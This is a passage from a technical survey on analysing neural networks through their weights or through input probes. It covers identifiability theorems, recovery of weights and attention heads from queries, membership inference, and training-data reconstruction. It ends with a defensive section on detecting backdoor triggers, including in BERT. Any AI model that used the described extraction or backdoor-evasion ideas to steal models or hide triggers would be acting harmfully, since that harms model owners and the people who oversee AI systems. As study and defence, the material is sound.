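*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports a larger gain from choosing questions adaptively, for a data-analysis agent tested on a 519-question benchmark. With 100 questions, the best adaptive method misjudged the agent's pass rate by 1.97 percentage points on average, and the best-performing type of fixed set by 2.65. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.03 and 1.40. The gain depended on a good statistical model of the agent. A simpler adaptive method, which assumed a single ability explains all the results, had an error of 2.92 with 100 questions, worse than the fixed set.

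Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, points out that asking questions one after another takes longer than asking them all at once. Different models also get different questions, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce. She and Lin chose a fixed set for their own agent because it was simpler to run, even though their best adaptive method was more accurate.

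## How many queries identify a model

Identifying one function on a list of n takes at most n − 1 queries, but a neural network's parameters can take infinitely many values, so there is no such list. Because a weight reader has all the parameters, Dayan and colleagues could prove that it can approximate any continuous function-level property. Sarangi and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of network, a finite number of responses can determine the whole function, even though a few hundred responses seem to contain much less information than the parameters.

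### Twice the number of parameters, plus one

Their first theorem covers networks whose output is an analytic function of the input and the parameters. An analytic function equals a power series near every point, so its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or sine activations are analytic, but ReLU networks are not, because ReLU has a corner at zero.

For an analytic network with q parameters, 2q + 1 output queries are enough. For almost any choice of probes, and for every pair of parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂,

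if f_θ₁(pⱼ) = f_θ₂(pⱼ) for j = 1, …, 2q + 1, then f_θ₁ and f_θ₂ are the same function.

"Almost any" means that the choices that fail have zero volume, so probes drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1. The analyst can fix the probes in advance and reuse them for every network of that architecture.

Sarangi and colleagues compare this to polynomials. Two points determine a straight line. More generally, a polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, and its values at n + 1 points determine it. That many values are enough because the difference between two such polynomials also has degree at most n, so it has at most n zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The difference between two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size. It depends on the parameters of both networks, 2q numbers in total, which is where the 2q comes from.

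For the one-parameter network f_θ(x) = sin(θx), the theorem gives a count of three probes. Before any probe, the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that might be confused fill a plane. A probe at x = 1 leaves only the pairs with equal sines, which lie on lines such as θ₂ = θ₁ + 2π. A second probe at x = √2 reduces most of these lines to isolated points. At one such point, θ₁ ≈ −2.031 and θ₂ ≈ 4.252, and both networks return −0.896 at the first probe and −0.266 at the second. A third probe at x = 0.5 separates them, with responses of −0.850 and 0.850. Almost any third probe separates all the remaining pairs of different functions at once.

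Some sets of probes cannot distinguish two different models, however many probes they contain. For example, sin(θx) and sin((θ + 2π)x) are equal whenever x is a whole number, so whole-number probes cannot tell them apart.

The bound also can't be lowered much. For networks with one hidden layer and sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues found sets of 2q − 2 probes at which two different networks agree. The problem persists when the probes move slightly, so random probes have a positive chance of failing. In general, a guarantee for almost any choice of probes therefore needs at least 2q − 1 probes.

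If the responses determine the function, they also determine every function-level property. This leads to a universality theorem for probing. Take a closed, bounded set K of parameter settings and almost any 2q + 1 probes. For any property Ψ that varies continuously with the function, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a classifier C such that

|Ψ(f_θ) − C(f_θ(p₁), …, f_θ(p₂q₊₁))| < ε for every θ in K

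The same probes can be used for every property and tolerance, although the classifier depends on both. For analytic networks, then, both reading the weights and probing only the outputs can in principle predict any continuous property of the function a network computes.

### Solving for one layer at a time

A tanh network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 3 × 32 = 96 parameters in the first layer, 33 × 32 = 1,056 in the second and 33 in the output layer, for a total of q = 1,185. The theorem therefore gives a figure of 2,371 output queries. If the analyst can also record the hidden values, 33 queries are enough for almost all parameter settings.

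The reason is that hidden values turn the problem into linear equations. Let xᵢ be the values of layer i for some probe and σ the activation function. Then

σ⁻¹(xᵢ) = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

The analyst has recorded both xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁, so only Wᵢ and bᵢ are unknown. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has 32 weights and a bias, and each probe gives one equation for these 33 unknowns, so 33 probes give enough equations. The same probes are also enough for the other layers. In general, the number of probes must exceed the width of the widest layer that feeds another layer, including the input layer.

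A smaller network makes the arithmetic visible:

y = 3·tanh(x + 0.5) + 5·tanh(−x + 1) − 2

| Probe | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 3.194 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.715 |
| −1 | −0.462 | 0.964 | 1.434 |

Applying the inverse tanh to the first neuron's values at x = 0 and x = 1 gives 0.5 and 1.5, so its bias is 0.5 and its weight is 1. Two probes cannot determine the output neuron's three unknowns. For example, outgoing weights of 4 and 5.582 with a bias of −2.905 also fit the first two rows, but they predict 0.627 in the third row, where the network returned 1.434. Sarangi and colleagues proved more generally that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, as many hidden-activation probes as the layer has neurons will fail to identify almost every target, whichever probes the analyst picks.

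The exceptions to the theorem include networks in which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and biases. Those neurons always have the same value, so the responses determine only the sum of their outgoing weights.

A more important restriction is that the activation can be undone only if different inputs always give different outputs, which is true of tanh but not of sine. The networks that store MNIST digits have exactly the widths in this example, but they use sine, so the figure of 33 doesn't apply to them. A second theorem by Sarangi and colleagues does apply, and it holds for every parameter setting. But it requires q plus the parameter count of the largest layer plus one, which is 1,185 + 1,056 + 1 = 2,242 probes, only slightly fewer than the 2,371 required with outputs alone.

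Even for tanh, the probes reduce the number of queries more than the amount of data. Each of the 33 probes produces 65 recorded values, or 2,145 numbers in total, against 2,371 from the output queries. The bigger gain is that the numbers are much easier to use, because they give linear equations, which have a standard solution, whereas the outputs alone give nonlinear equations that combine 1,185 unknowns.

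Sarangi and colleagues saw this difference when they tried to reconstruct small networks by training a copy to match the recorded responses. For a tanh network with two hidden layers of four neurons, training on hidden values produced an essentially exact copy once there were enough probes. Copies trained on outputs alone improved slowly and kept a much larger error. Those copies may have failed because training got stuck, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to find a matching network by training than of how much information the outputs contain.

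### A bump between the probes

No finite number of output queries can identify every ReLU network. The proof needs only three hidden neurons:

g(x) = max(0, x − c + h) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − h)

This function is a triangular bump. It rises from zero at c − h to a height of h at c, falls back to zero at c + h, and is zero everywhere else. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With c = 0.55 and h = 0.04, the bump fits between 0.51 and 0.59, so the network returns 0 at every probe. At x = 0.6, for example, the three terms are 0.09 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0. A bump with h = 0.02 also returns 0 at every probe, but the two networks return 0.04 and 0.02 at x = 0.55. Making the outgoing weights a thousand times larger would raise the bumps to 40 and 20 without changing the output at any probe.

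More queries only narrow the gaps between them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because a network that is zero everywhere outputs 0 for every query, and so does a network that is zero except for a bump between the queries. An analytic network can't be zero everywhere except on a bump, because if it is zero on a whole interval, it is zero everywhere.

Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification with a probabilistic guarantee. They draw N probes at random from some distribution of inputs and consider every network of the target's architecture that matches its outputs at all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, each of these networks differs from the target on at most a share ε of inputs from the same distribution, provided the parameters and inputs are bounded and

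N ≥ (6/ε) · [qL · ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)]

where L is the number of layers with weights, H the number of hidden neurons and e ≈ 2.718. A bump can still escape notice, but only if inputs rarely land on it.

For a ReLU network with the same widths as the tanh example, setting ε and δ to 0.05 gives about 5.6 million queries. Recording the hidden values removes the factor L in front of the logarithm and lowers the figure to about 1.6 million. Hidden values help less here than with tanh because an output of 0 from a ReLU neuron shows only that its input was not positive, which gives an inequality instead of an equation.

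### Recovering attention layers

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. It is analytic, so the 2q + 1 bound applies, but its formula also allows more direct methods of recovery.

The input is a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_N, each a vector with d entries. In the simplest case, the model has one attention head and outputs a single number. Each token xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(xᵢᵀWx_N), where x_N is the last token, and the output is the weighted average of the values xᵢᵀv. The unknowns are the d × d matrix W and the vector v.

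*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover v and W with d + d² queries, provided v isn't zero. The only token in a one-token sequence has a weight of 1, so W has no effect and d such queries reveal v. Two-token sequences then reveal W. For example, let d = 1, v = 2 and W = 0.5. The sequence (1) returns v = 2. The sequence (2, 1) returns 3.245, a weighted average of the values 4 and 2, so the first token has a weight of (3.245 − 2)/2 = 0.6225. The logarithm of the ratio between the two weights equals W times the difference between the tokens times the last token. The difference and the last token are both 1 here, so W = ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5.

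W often has low rank because each head uses far fewer dimensions than the tokens have. If the rank is at most r, the number of queries falls to the order of rd. With 4,096 dimensions per token and 128 per head, d² is about 16.8 million and rd is about 524,000, before constant factors.

Several heads are harder to recover than one because the analyst sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their v vectors, so no query can recover them separately. Bhattamishra and colleagues left the general problem open. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, solved it by merging such heads and recovering the merged heads.

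Their method repeats a token a varying number of times. The sequence begins with q + u, followed by m copies of q. After subtracting the response to q alone, what remains is

R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ / (m + rₕ), with rₕ = exp(uᵀWₕq) and cₕ = uᵀvₕ

Each head h contributes one fraction with two unknowns, rₕ and cₕ. With H heads there are 2H unknowns, and the values R(1), …, R(2H) determine all of them. Each choice of u and q therefore gives one pair (rₕ, cₕ) per head, but the pairs from different choices still have to be matched by head. To match them, Kim and Kim also query sums of the chosen vectors. The logarithm of rₕ for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its logarithms for u₁ and u₂, and for random vectors this holds only when all three values come from the same head.

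The total is 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, all fixed in advance. A layer with eight heads and d = 64 has 33,280 unknowns and takes 131,057 queries.

Sarangi and colleagues study stacks of attention layers without the feed-forward and normalization layers of an ordinary transformer. If the analyst can record the output of every layer, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably designed probes identify almost every such stack, where h is the largest number of heads in a layer. With eight heads and d = 64, that is 1,089 probes. Comparing this count with 131,057 is misleading, because Kim and Kim receive one number per query, while these probes return a full vector for every token. Across all the tokens in the construction, the probes return 372,928 numbers even for a single layer.

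In a test on a two-layer stack with d = 4 and two heads per layer, Sarangi and colleagues reconstructed the function from nine probes when they recorded both layers, although the theorem specifies 21. They needed about 31 when they recorded only the final output.

### What rounding does to recovery

All these results assume exact responses, but a computer rounds them. For a single head, Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that recovery still works if the errors are small enough. For example, suppose d = 64, W has norm at most 8, no nonzero entry of v is smaller than 0.1, and the analyst wants to know W to within 0.1. The conditions in the proof then require responses accurate to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The proof doesn't rule out a method that tolerates larger errors.

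With several heads, the problem is much worse. Kim and Kim recovered every head in every test when the responses were accurate to 180 digits. They then rounded only the responses to double precision (about 16 significant digits) and counted a run as successful if each head's total parameter error was below 0.01.

| Token dimension | Heads | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 of 100 |
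| 3 | 8 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 of 100 |

These layers are tiny, and in theory the queries still determine their parameters, but very different parameters can produce almost the same responses. This is a failure to recover parameters with one particular algorithm, so a classifier might still learn something from the rounded responses. But the failure shows that the exact theorems guarantee little about real measurements.

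The same problem can affect the layer-by-layer method for tanh networks. A neuron with an input of 4 returns 0.9993, and one with an input of 5 returns 0.9999. If the outputs are rounded to three decimals, the first becomes 0.999, and applying the inverse of tanh gives 3.8 instead of 4. The second becomes 1, which has no finite inverse.

### HiddenProbe

Sarangi and colleagues used the theory to motivate a practical method, HiddenProbe. Like ProbeGen, it learns one set of probes for all target models and generates them from short codes. It also records the hidden values but doesn't try to reconstruct the parameters.

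HiddenProbe describes each hidden neuron by the list of its values across all the probes. In the two-neuron ReLU network from the earlier examples, probes at x = 2 and x = 0 give the lists (5, 1) and (2, 4). Swapping the neurons swaps the lists, so HiddenProbe treats each layer as an unordered set of lists. For stored images, it adds four summary statistics to each neuron's list and a label for its layer. A transformer then processes the lists together with the final outputs and predicts the class. For image classifiers, each list describes a channel instead of a neuron. For target transformers, HiddenProbe records the outputs of whole blocks and uses 256 probes instead of the usual 128.

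The table shows HiddenProbe's scores and its lead over both ProbeGen and the best weight reader that uses no probes. Scores are accuracy for INRs and Kendall's τ for the rest.

| Target models | HiddenProbe | Lead over ProbeGen | Lead over best weight reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INRs | 0.986 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Fashion-MNIST INRs | 0.886 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10 INRs | 0.580 | 0.010 | 0.192 |
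| CIFAR-10 INRs, augmented | 0.606 | 0.043 | −0.028 |
| MNIST classifiers | 0.966 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Fashion-MNIST classifiers | 0.957 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| SVHN classifiers | 0.957 | 0.084 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR10-GS | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR10 Wild Park | 0.940 | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| MNIST transformers | 0.920 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| AG News transformers | 0.916 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

HiddenProbe beats the weight-reading methods on every collection except augmented CIFAR-10, where the Neural Functional Transformer leads, so it wins on ten of eleven. HiddenProbe's lead of 0.002 on AG News is too small to be meaningful, since the standard errors are 0.002 and 0.001.

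Several of the gains over ProbeGen are small too. On Wild Park, the difference is 0.008 and both scores have a standard error of 0.006. The gains on SVHN and the transformers are much more convincing. Among transformers with over 80% accuracy, where ProbeGen did worst relative to weight readers, HiddenProbe raises τ from 0.851 to 0.898 on MNIST and from 0.855 to 0.901 on AG News, slightly ahead of the best weight reader on both datasets.

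Sarangi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hidden values. That is plausible, and both methods had the same number of trainable parameters. But HiddenProbe also processes its responses with a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the hidden values. In a test that varied the number of probes, HiddenProbe matched or beat ProbeGen with at most half as many, though these results come from a single random seed.

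### Why the theorems don't explain 128 probes

The theory cannot explain these scores. The networks that store the images use sine activations, and for these the theorems require 2,371 output probes or 2,242 hidden-activation probes, but HiddenProbe uses 128. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that the result for activations like tanh doesn't cover these networks, and they don't claim that the learned probes meet the conditions for exact identification.

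The theorems also don't establish whether HiddenProbe's probes work for image classifiers. The theorems hold for almost any set of probes among all possible images, which allows exceptions with zero total volume. HiddenProbe generates each image probe from a code of only 32 numbers, so the sets of 128 images it can generate have zero total volume and could all be exceptions.

Predicting a property usually takes far less information than identifying the function, which better explains why a few queries can be enough. For an MNIST INR, 784 queries, one per pixel, reproduce the whole image. The theorem's 2,371 queries would also determine the network's output between pixels, which isn't needed to recognize the digit. The bound is also the same for every property of a given architecture, so it can't explain why ProbeGen needed only 16 probes to rank the Wild Park classifiers well but kept improving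 up to 128 on Fashion-MNIST.

The universality theorem for probing, like those for weight readers, shows only that a suitable predictor exists, not how to train it. The identification theorems show that only one function fits the responses, but finding it from outputs alone may be very hard. Even when hidden values are available, the reconstruction procedure for stacks of attention layers assumes that the analyst can fit each layer perfectly, and Sarangi and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will achieve this.

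### Are hidden values still an outside view?

HiddenProbe is a form of input probing, because its predictor receives only the model's responses to chosen inputs. But it lacks one of probing's main practical advantages, the ability to use finished probes on a closed model behind an API. HiddenProbe needs the value of every neuron, and recording those values normally requires running the model on one's own computer, which means already having the weights.

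A user could solve for the weights of the tanh network with 1,185 parameters from 33 precise responses that include all its hidden values, for nearly any setting of those weights. A company that returned all the hidden values of such a network but kept the weights secret would therefore be giving users almost the equivalent of its parameters.

Recording hidden values also brings back some of the sensitivity to neuron order and scale that output-only probing avoids. How much depends on where the analyst records. In transformers, HiddenProbe records only the output of each block, so changes to the matrices inside an attention head don't affect its data if they cancel each other out.

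Since HiddenProbe needs this much access, the fairest comparison is with methods that also use the weights. HiddenProbe beats the 128-probe version of Neural Graphs, which also reads the parameters, by 14 points on the Fashion-MNIST INRs and by 0.055 in τ on Wild Park. The two methods learn their probes differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an analyst who has the weights can apparently get better predictions on these tasks by using them only to run the model than by also reading them.

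## Properties that only one approach can detect

The standard benchmarks all ask about the function a network computes, so none of them can show what outputs leave out. Two tiny ReLU networks can. Each has one hidden neuron and no biases:

f(x) = 1 · max(0, 1·x)

g(x) = 0.1 · max(0, 10·x)

Consider two ReLU networks without biases, each with one hidden unit: f has weights 1 and 1, and g has weights 10 and 0.1. Both return x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so they agree on every input. Their squared weight norms are 1² + 1² = 2 and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. A predictor that sees only outputs receives the same responses from f and g, however many inputs it tries, so it has to give the same estimate of the squared norm for both. That estimate must be wrong by at least 49 for one of them. Anyone who has the weights can compute the norm exactly by squaring and adding them.

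The same difference is unhelpful when the label depends only on the function. An accuracy predictor should give f and g the same score, but reordering neurons cannot turn the weights (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). A metanetwork that handles only permutation symmetry therefore has to learn from examples that the two are equivalent. ScaleGMN avoids this because its design also accounts for scaling symmetry.

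This limitation applies only when probing is restricted to outputs. Probing hidden activations can also separate the pair, since at x = 1 the hidden neuron has the value 1 in f and 10 in g. For tanh networks, Sarangi and colleagues proved that enough hidden values determine almost any setting of the parameters, and therefore the norm.

Outputs alone can sometimes determine the parameters. If the network uses tanh instead of ReLU, it computes a·tanh(wx). Its output levels off at ±a for large inputs, and its slope at zero is aw. These two measurements determine a and w up to flipping both signs, which doesn't affect the norm. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) reports a similar recovery for larger networks trained on MNIST. The method trains a copy to match the target network's responses to noisy inputs, and it recovered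 the weights of networks with up to 100 times as many parameters as training examples.

A probing method can sometimes predict a property that a network's outputs do not determine. In a collection of models trained in similar ways, larger weights may tend to go with more confident outputs, so a probing method may be able to predict weight size from confidence better than chance. The pair f and g shows that such a prediction is not guaranteed to be correct for ReLU networks.

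### Four kinds of target

Dayan and colleagues sort weight space learning tasks by their inputs and outputs. Their scheme makes it fairly clear for which tasks a network's outputs are enough.

| What the method must return | Examples | Are outputs enough in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| A value that depends on the function | Test accuracy, class of a stored image | Yes |
| A value that depends on the parameters | Weight norm, curvature of the loss | Not in general |
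| A new function made from the old one | Editing a stored image or 3D scene, adapting a model to new data | Yes, for the function itself |
| One value for each parameter | Pruning masks, gradients | No |

The answer for accuracy and image classification follows from the theorems on probing, although the guarantee is only approximate for ReLU networks.

Querying can't detect the curvature of the error, for the same reason it can't detect the norm. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1. For a network a·max(0, wx) with positive weights, the squared error is (aw − 1)², which is zero for both f and g. The second derivatives with respect to w and a are then 2a² and 2w². They add up to 4 for f and 200.02 for g, so the error rises far more steeply around g. Researchers use curvature to estimate how uncertain a model's predictions are and how much individual training examples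 influenced the model.

The gradients of f and g also differ, so the same training step changes their outputs by very different amounts, even though no query could tell the two networks apart beforehand. If the target is changed to 2, the gradient with respect to (w, a) is (−2, −2) for f and (−0.2, −20) for g. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of f are both 1.2, and it returns 1.44 at x = 1. The weights of g are 10.02 and 2.1, and it returns about 21.

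Pruning means deleting connections to make a network smaller, and a pruning mask marks which ones to keep. A simple rule deletes every weight below some size. With a threshold of 0.5, this rule leaves f intact but deletes g's outgoing weight of 0.1, so g returns 0 for every input. Neuron order is another obstacle for output-only probing, even in the tanh case. Swapping two neurons leaves the outputs the same, but the mask must be reordered to match, and the outputs don't show which neuron comes first in the file.

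Having the parameters is a clear advantage for detecting these properties, but a trained metanetwork isn't always needed to read them, since computing a weight norm or applying a size threshold takes a line of code. A metanetwork is more useful when the exact calculation is unknown or takes a lot of compute, as with curvature or the masks that let a pruned network train well.

### Editing a network

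Editing is less clear-cut. Kahana and colleagues list it as something probing cannot do. Yet Sarangi and colleagues proved that output-only probing can approximate any continuous edit of an analytic network's function. For any such edit T and tolerance ε, there is a network ψ with

‖T(f_θ)(y) − ψ(f_θ(p₁), …, f_θ(p₂q₊₁), y)‖ < ε

for every input y and every θ in a closed, bounded set. Given the probe responses and a position y, ψ returns the edited image's brightness at that position. The two statements are compatible, since ψ produces the edited picture and not an edited version of the original parameters. Someone who wanted a network could train a new INR on that picture, at the cost of a fresh training run.

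Weight readers skip that step by turning the parameters of one network directly into those of another. Dayan and colleagues tested this on the MNIST INRs, using dilation as the edit. Dilation gives each pixel the brightest value in the 3 × 3 block around it, which thickens a digit's strokes. Their metanetwork predicts a change to the INR's parameters and is trained by comparing the image the changed INR produces with the correctly dilated digit.

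Their theory had suggested a weakness in this setup. Existing metanetworks return a network of the same size as the original, but a ReLU network of a given size can have only so many linear pieces, and an edit can require more. Zooming out, for example, keeps the old scene at a smaller scale and adds new surroundings, which may be too much detail for a network of the original size. Dayan and colleagues therefore had their metanetwork predict k networks and averaged those networks' outputs. The table gives the mean squared error of the pictures, multiplied by 100.

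| Networks predicted (k) | DWSNet | Graph metanetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.06 |

The error of 1.06 is 34% lower than the 1.60 of the best earlier method, which also used gradients, and 46% lower than that of the same graph metanetwork with a single output network. Narrower hidden layers kept the metanetworks themselves from growing.

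The edited digit is stored in eight INRs with 9,480 parameters in total, while the earlier methods had to fit it into 1,185. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the output network limited the earlier methods, which is what Dayan and colleagues set out to test. It doesn't show that their metanetwork analyzes the original INR any better. The formal proof covers ReLU networks, while these INRs use sine activations, although Dayan and colleagues expect the argument to carry over.

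As with classifying INRs, an analyst could get the image more easily by running the INR at all 784 pixels and taking the maximum over each block. The parameters matter here because the task requires a network as its output.

Generating new networks depends on parameters more directly. *WeightCLIP* (2026) describes two common approaches, autoencoders and diffusion models. An autoencoder compresses a network's weights into a short code and learns to rebuild the weights from that code, so the weights are both its input and its target. *WeightCLIP* uses information about the training datasets to shape these codes, so it can also search for models by dataset.

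### Does training history leave a mark on outputs?

Researchers disagree about whether a network's parameters preserve more information than its outputs do about how long it trained and on what data. The parameters could preserve more because many training recipes penalize a large weight norm, which favors a lower-norm solution f over a higher-norm solution g even when both fit the data equally well. A network could drift from g toward f late in training while its outputs barely changed, and only the weights would show how long the drift had lasted. This may partly explain why a weight reader predicted the training step of recurrent networks more consistently than probing did.

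The sharpest disagreement concerns membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on that record, which anyone with the record's correct label can compute from the outputs. Their proof assumes that training produces parameters w with probability proportional to

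exp(−(1/T) · Σ mᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ))

where ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on record zᵢ, mᵢ is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if not, and T measures the randomness of training. To test record z₁, compare this expression for m₁ = 1 and m₁ = 0. The terms for all the other records cancel, leaving exp(−ℓ(w, z₁)/T) and a factor that doesn't depend on w. Nothing else about the parameters matters.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption. Networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a definite size, and the formula describes an idealized process whose steps shrink to nothing. They derived a different distribution for the realistic case. The best attack then also depends on terms such as

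‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(w, z₁)‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the record and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Both can differ between networks with the same outputs, as they do for f and g. In simple settings, the attack they built from this result beat earlier attacks of both kinds, including output-based ones that use reference models, which are extra models trained with and without the record for comparison.

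The newer proof has its own assumptions, which are that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that removing one record leaves the minimum's loss and curvature almost unchanged. It shows that outputs are not always enough, but it doesn't measure how much they miss on a large model.

The older view is still common. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) considers output-based attacks nearly as effective as those that use the parameters, on the grounds that the best strategy depends mainly on the loss, a premise Suri and colleagues dispute. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that the best-established attacks use only outputs even when the weights are public. This is weaker evidence for the older view than it looks, because Suri and colleagues argue that the 2019 theorem discouraged researchers from developing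 attacks that use parameters.

### Recovering the training data

Membership inference asks about one record at a time. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to recover the overall mixture of data behind a fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model that someone has trained further. They start with the weights before and after fine-tuning, θ_base and θ_ref, and in the simplest version fill in the missing path with evenly spaced points on a straight line:

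θ̃ₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ_base + αₜθ_ref

At each point, the researchers take sample texts from every category and calculate which way training on each text would push the weights. Texts from categories that made up much of the fine-tuning data should push the weights more strongly toward θ_ref. A small network, trained on data mixtures that the researchers created, uses the strength of these pushes to estimate each category's proportion of the fine-tuning data.

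The tests covered two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, with four text collections and 40 mixtures of each. The table shows the average error in the estimated proportions, so 0.05 means five percentage points per category.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP without the trained network | 0.086 | 0.127 |
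| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The mixture clearly affects BERT's outputs, since membership inference does much better there than assuming equal proportions. On GPT-2, membership inference barely improves on that assumption. The full version of WARP has an average error about a quarter lower than that of membership inference on both models. But on BERT, with straight-line paths, it has higher errors than membership inference on two of the four collections (0.092 against 0.074, and 0.042 against 0.029).

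The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using weights instead of outputs. WARP runs the model on labeled texts to calculate gradients, so it is partly a probing method. Membership inference judges individual texts, so a predictor trained to estimate mixtures from outputs might narrow the gap.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's weights to pick texts from a large public corpus that could replace the unknown fine-tuning data. In some cases, a model trained on the chosen texts came close to the original's performance. This helps someone who wants to reproduce a model, but the chosen texts may not include any that the original learned from.

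*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that when a language model reads another network's weights and names the right dataset, it may be relying on what it already knows about public datasets. For example, it could guess MNIST from the network's 784 inputs and ten outputs, without using the values of the weights.

*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) avoids this problem by creating the trace deliberately. During training, one of a network's 51 inputs carried the correct answer plus noise, and during testing it carried only noise. The network learned to rely on that input and so failed the test. Four language models, including Claude Fable 5.2, were given only the weights and had to find the input and remove its influence. None of them beat a one-line statistic computed from the same weights. Varying each input in turn and observing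 the outputs should also show which one the network relies on.

Querying a model is sometimes more practical than reading its weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* points out that nobody can inspect a large model's weights to establish whether it has memorized something, whereas extraction attacks recover training data from models. In Europe, it is also a legal question what privacy attacks prove about a model. Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that a model could count as personal data if it is vulnerable to membership inference or to model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data. Hamburg's data protection authority maintains that large language models don't store personal data, and that membership inference shows only how likely it is that a record was used in training.

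### Withheld parameters and mixed architectures

In principle, anything that can be learned about a model from its outputs is also contained in its parameters and architecture. In practice, many properties can be detected only by querying, because the parameters are unavailable or too inconvenient to analyze. The clearest case is a model whose owner keeps the parameters private.

Probing is also easier to apply to collections of mixed architectures. Graph metanetworks can process these collections, but someone has to decide how to represent each new kind of layer as a graph, whereas a probe can be fed to any network that accepts it as input. Sarangi and colleagues attribute probing's strong results on CIFAR10 Wild Park to this flexibility. The scores fit that explanation, since ProbeGen leads the best weight reader by 0.058 there and by only 0.016 on CIFAR10-GS, where every network has the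 same layout. But the collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Learning the probes normally requires gradients through the target models. Herrmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that policy gradient methods, which improve inputs by trial and error, could remove this requirement. Learned probes could then be used on models that are impossible or too computationally demanding to differentiate.

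### When outputs mean different things

Probing requires inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every model. This can fail even when two classifiers recognize the same things, because they may order their outputs differently. If one lists "dog" first and the other lists "cat" first, they can return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the same photograph. Probing removes permutation symmetry at every layer except this output layer. Many methods that read weights have the same problem, because they attach a fixed label to each output neuron.

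Individual outputs may still be comparable across models. In their work on ProbeLog, which describes each output separately, Kahana and colleagues took ten vision transformers pretrained on images in different ways and fine-tuned them all on CIFAR-10. They recorded how each of the 100 outputs responded to 1,000 photographs. An output's responses usually resembled those of outputs for the same category in other models more than those of other outputs in its own model.

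ProbeLog takes one output of a classifier and searches for another that recognizes the same thing. In a collection of 1,500 classifiers, its first result was correct in 72.8% of searches, compared with none when the search used a description of the whole model. ProbeLog compares responses only to the photographs that activate the query output most, and using every photograph lowered its figure to 59.9%. Whole-model descriptions did better when the queries came from public Hugging Face models, succeeding in 21.0% of searches, against 40.6% for ProbeLog.

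ProbeLog identifies what an output recognizes, but that alone doesn't give the accuracy of the whole classifier. To estimate accuracy, a predictor could use summaries that ignore the order of the outputs, such as entropy, which is the same for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Entropy alone was enough to rank the Wild Park networks fairly well, but those networks all had the same ten classes. An evenly spread response has an entropy of 2.30 with ten classes and 4.61 with a hundred, so comparing networks with different numbers of classes would need some correction. These summaries don't help when the networks take different kinds of input, because a photograph can't serve as a probe for a network that reads text.

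## Finding hidden backdoors: weight analysis and trigger search

A backdoor, or trojan, is behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a colored patch in a photograph or a phrase in a text. The network works normally on other inputs, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. Having a backdoor is a function-level property, because two models with the same output for every input respond to a trigger in the same way. A query containing the trigger would therefore expose the backdoor, but the analyst doesn't know the trigger. The language model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 28 trillion three-token phrases, and a backdoor might respond to just one of them.

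Backdoors are the hardest test for fixed probes because, whatever finite set of queries is chosen, a ReLU network can behave differently in a small region those queries miss. A guarantee about most inputs doesn't cover a trigger that almost never occurs. Weight reading looks more promising, because the parameters that produce the behavior are in the file whether or not anyone activates it.

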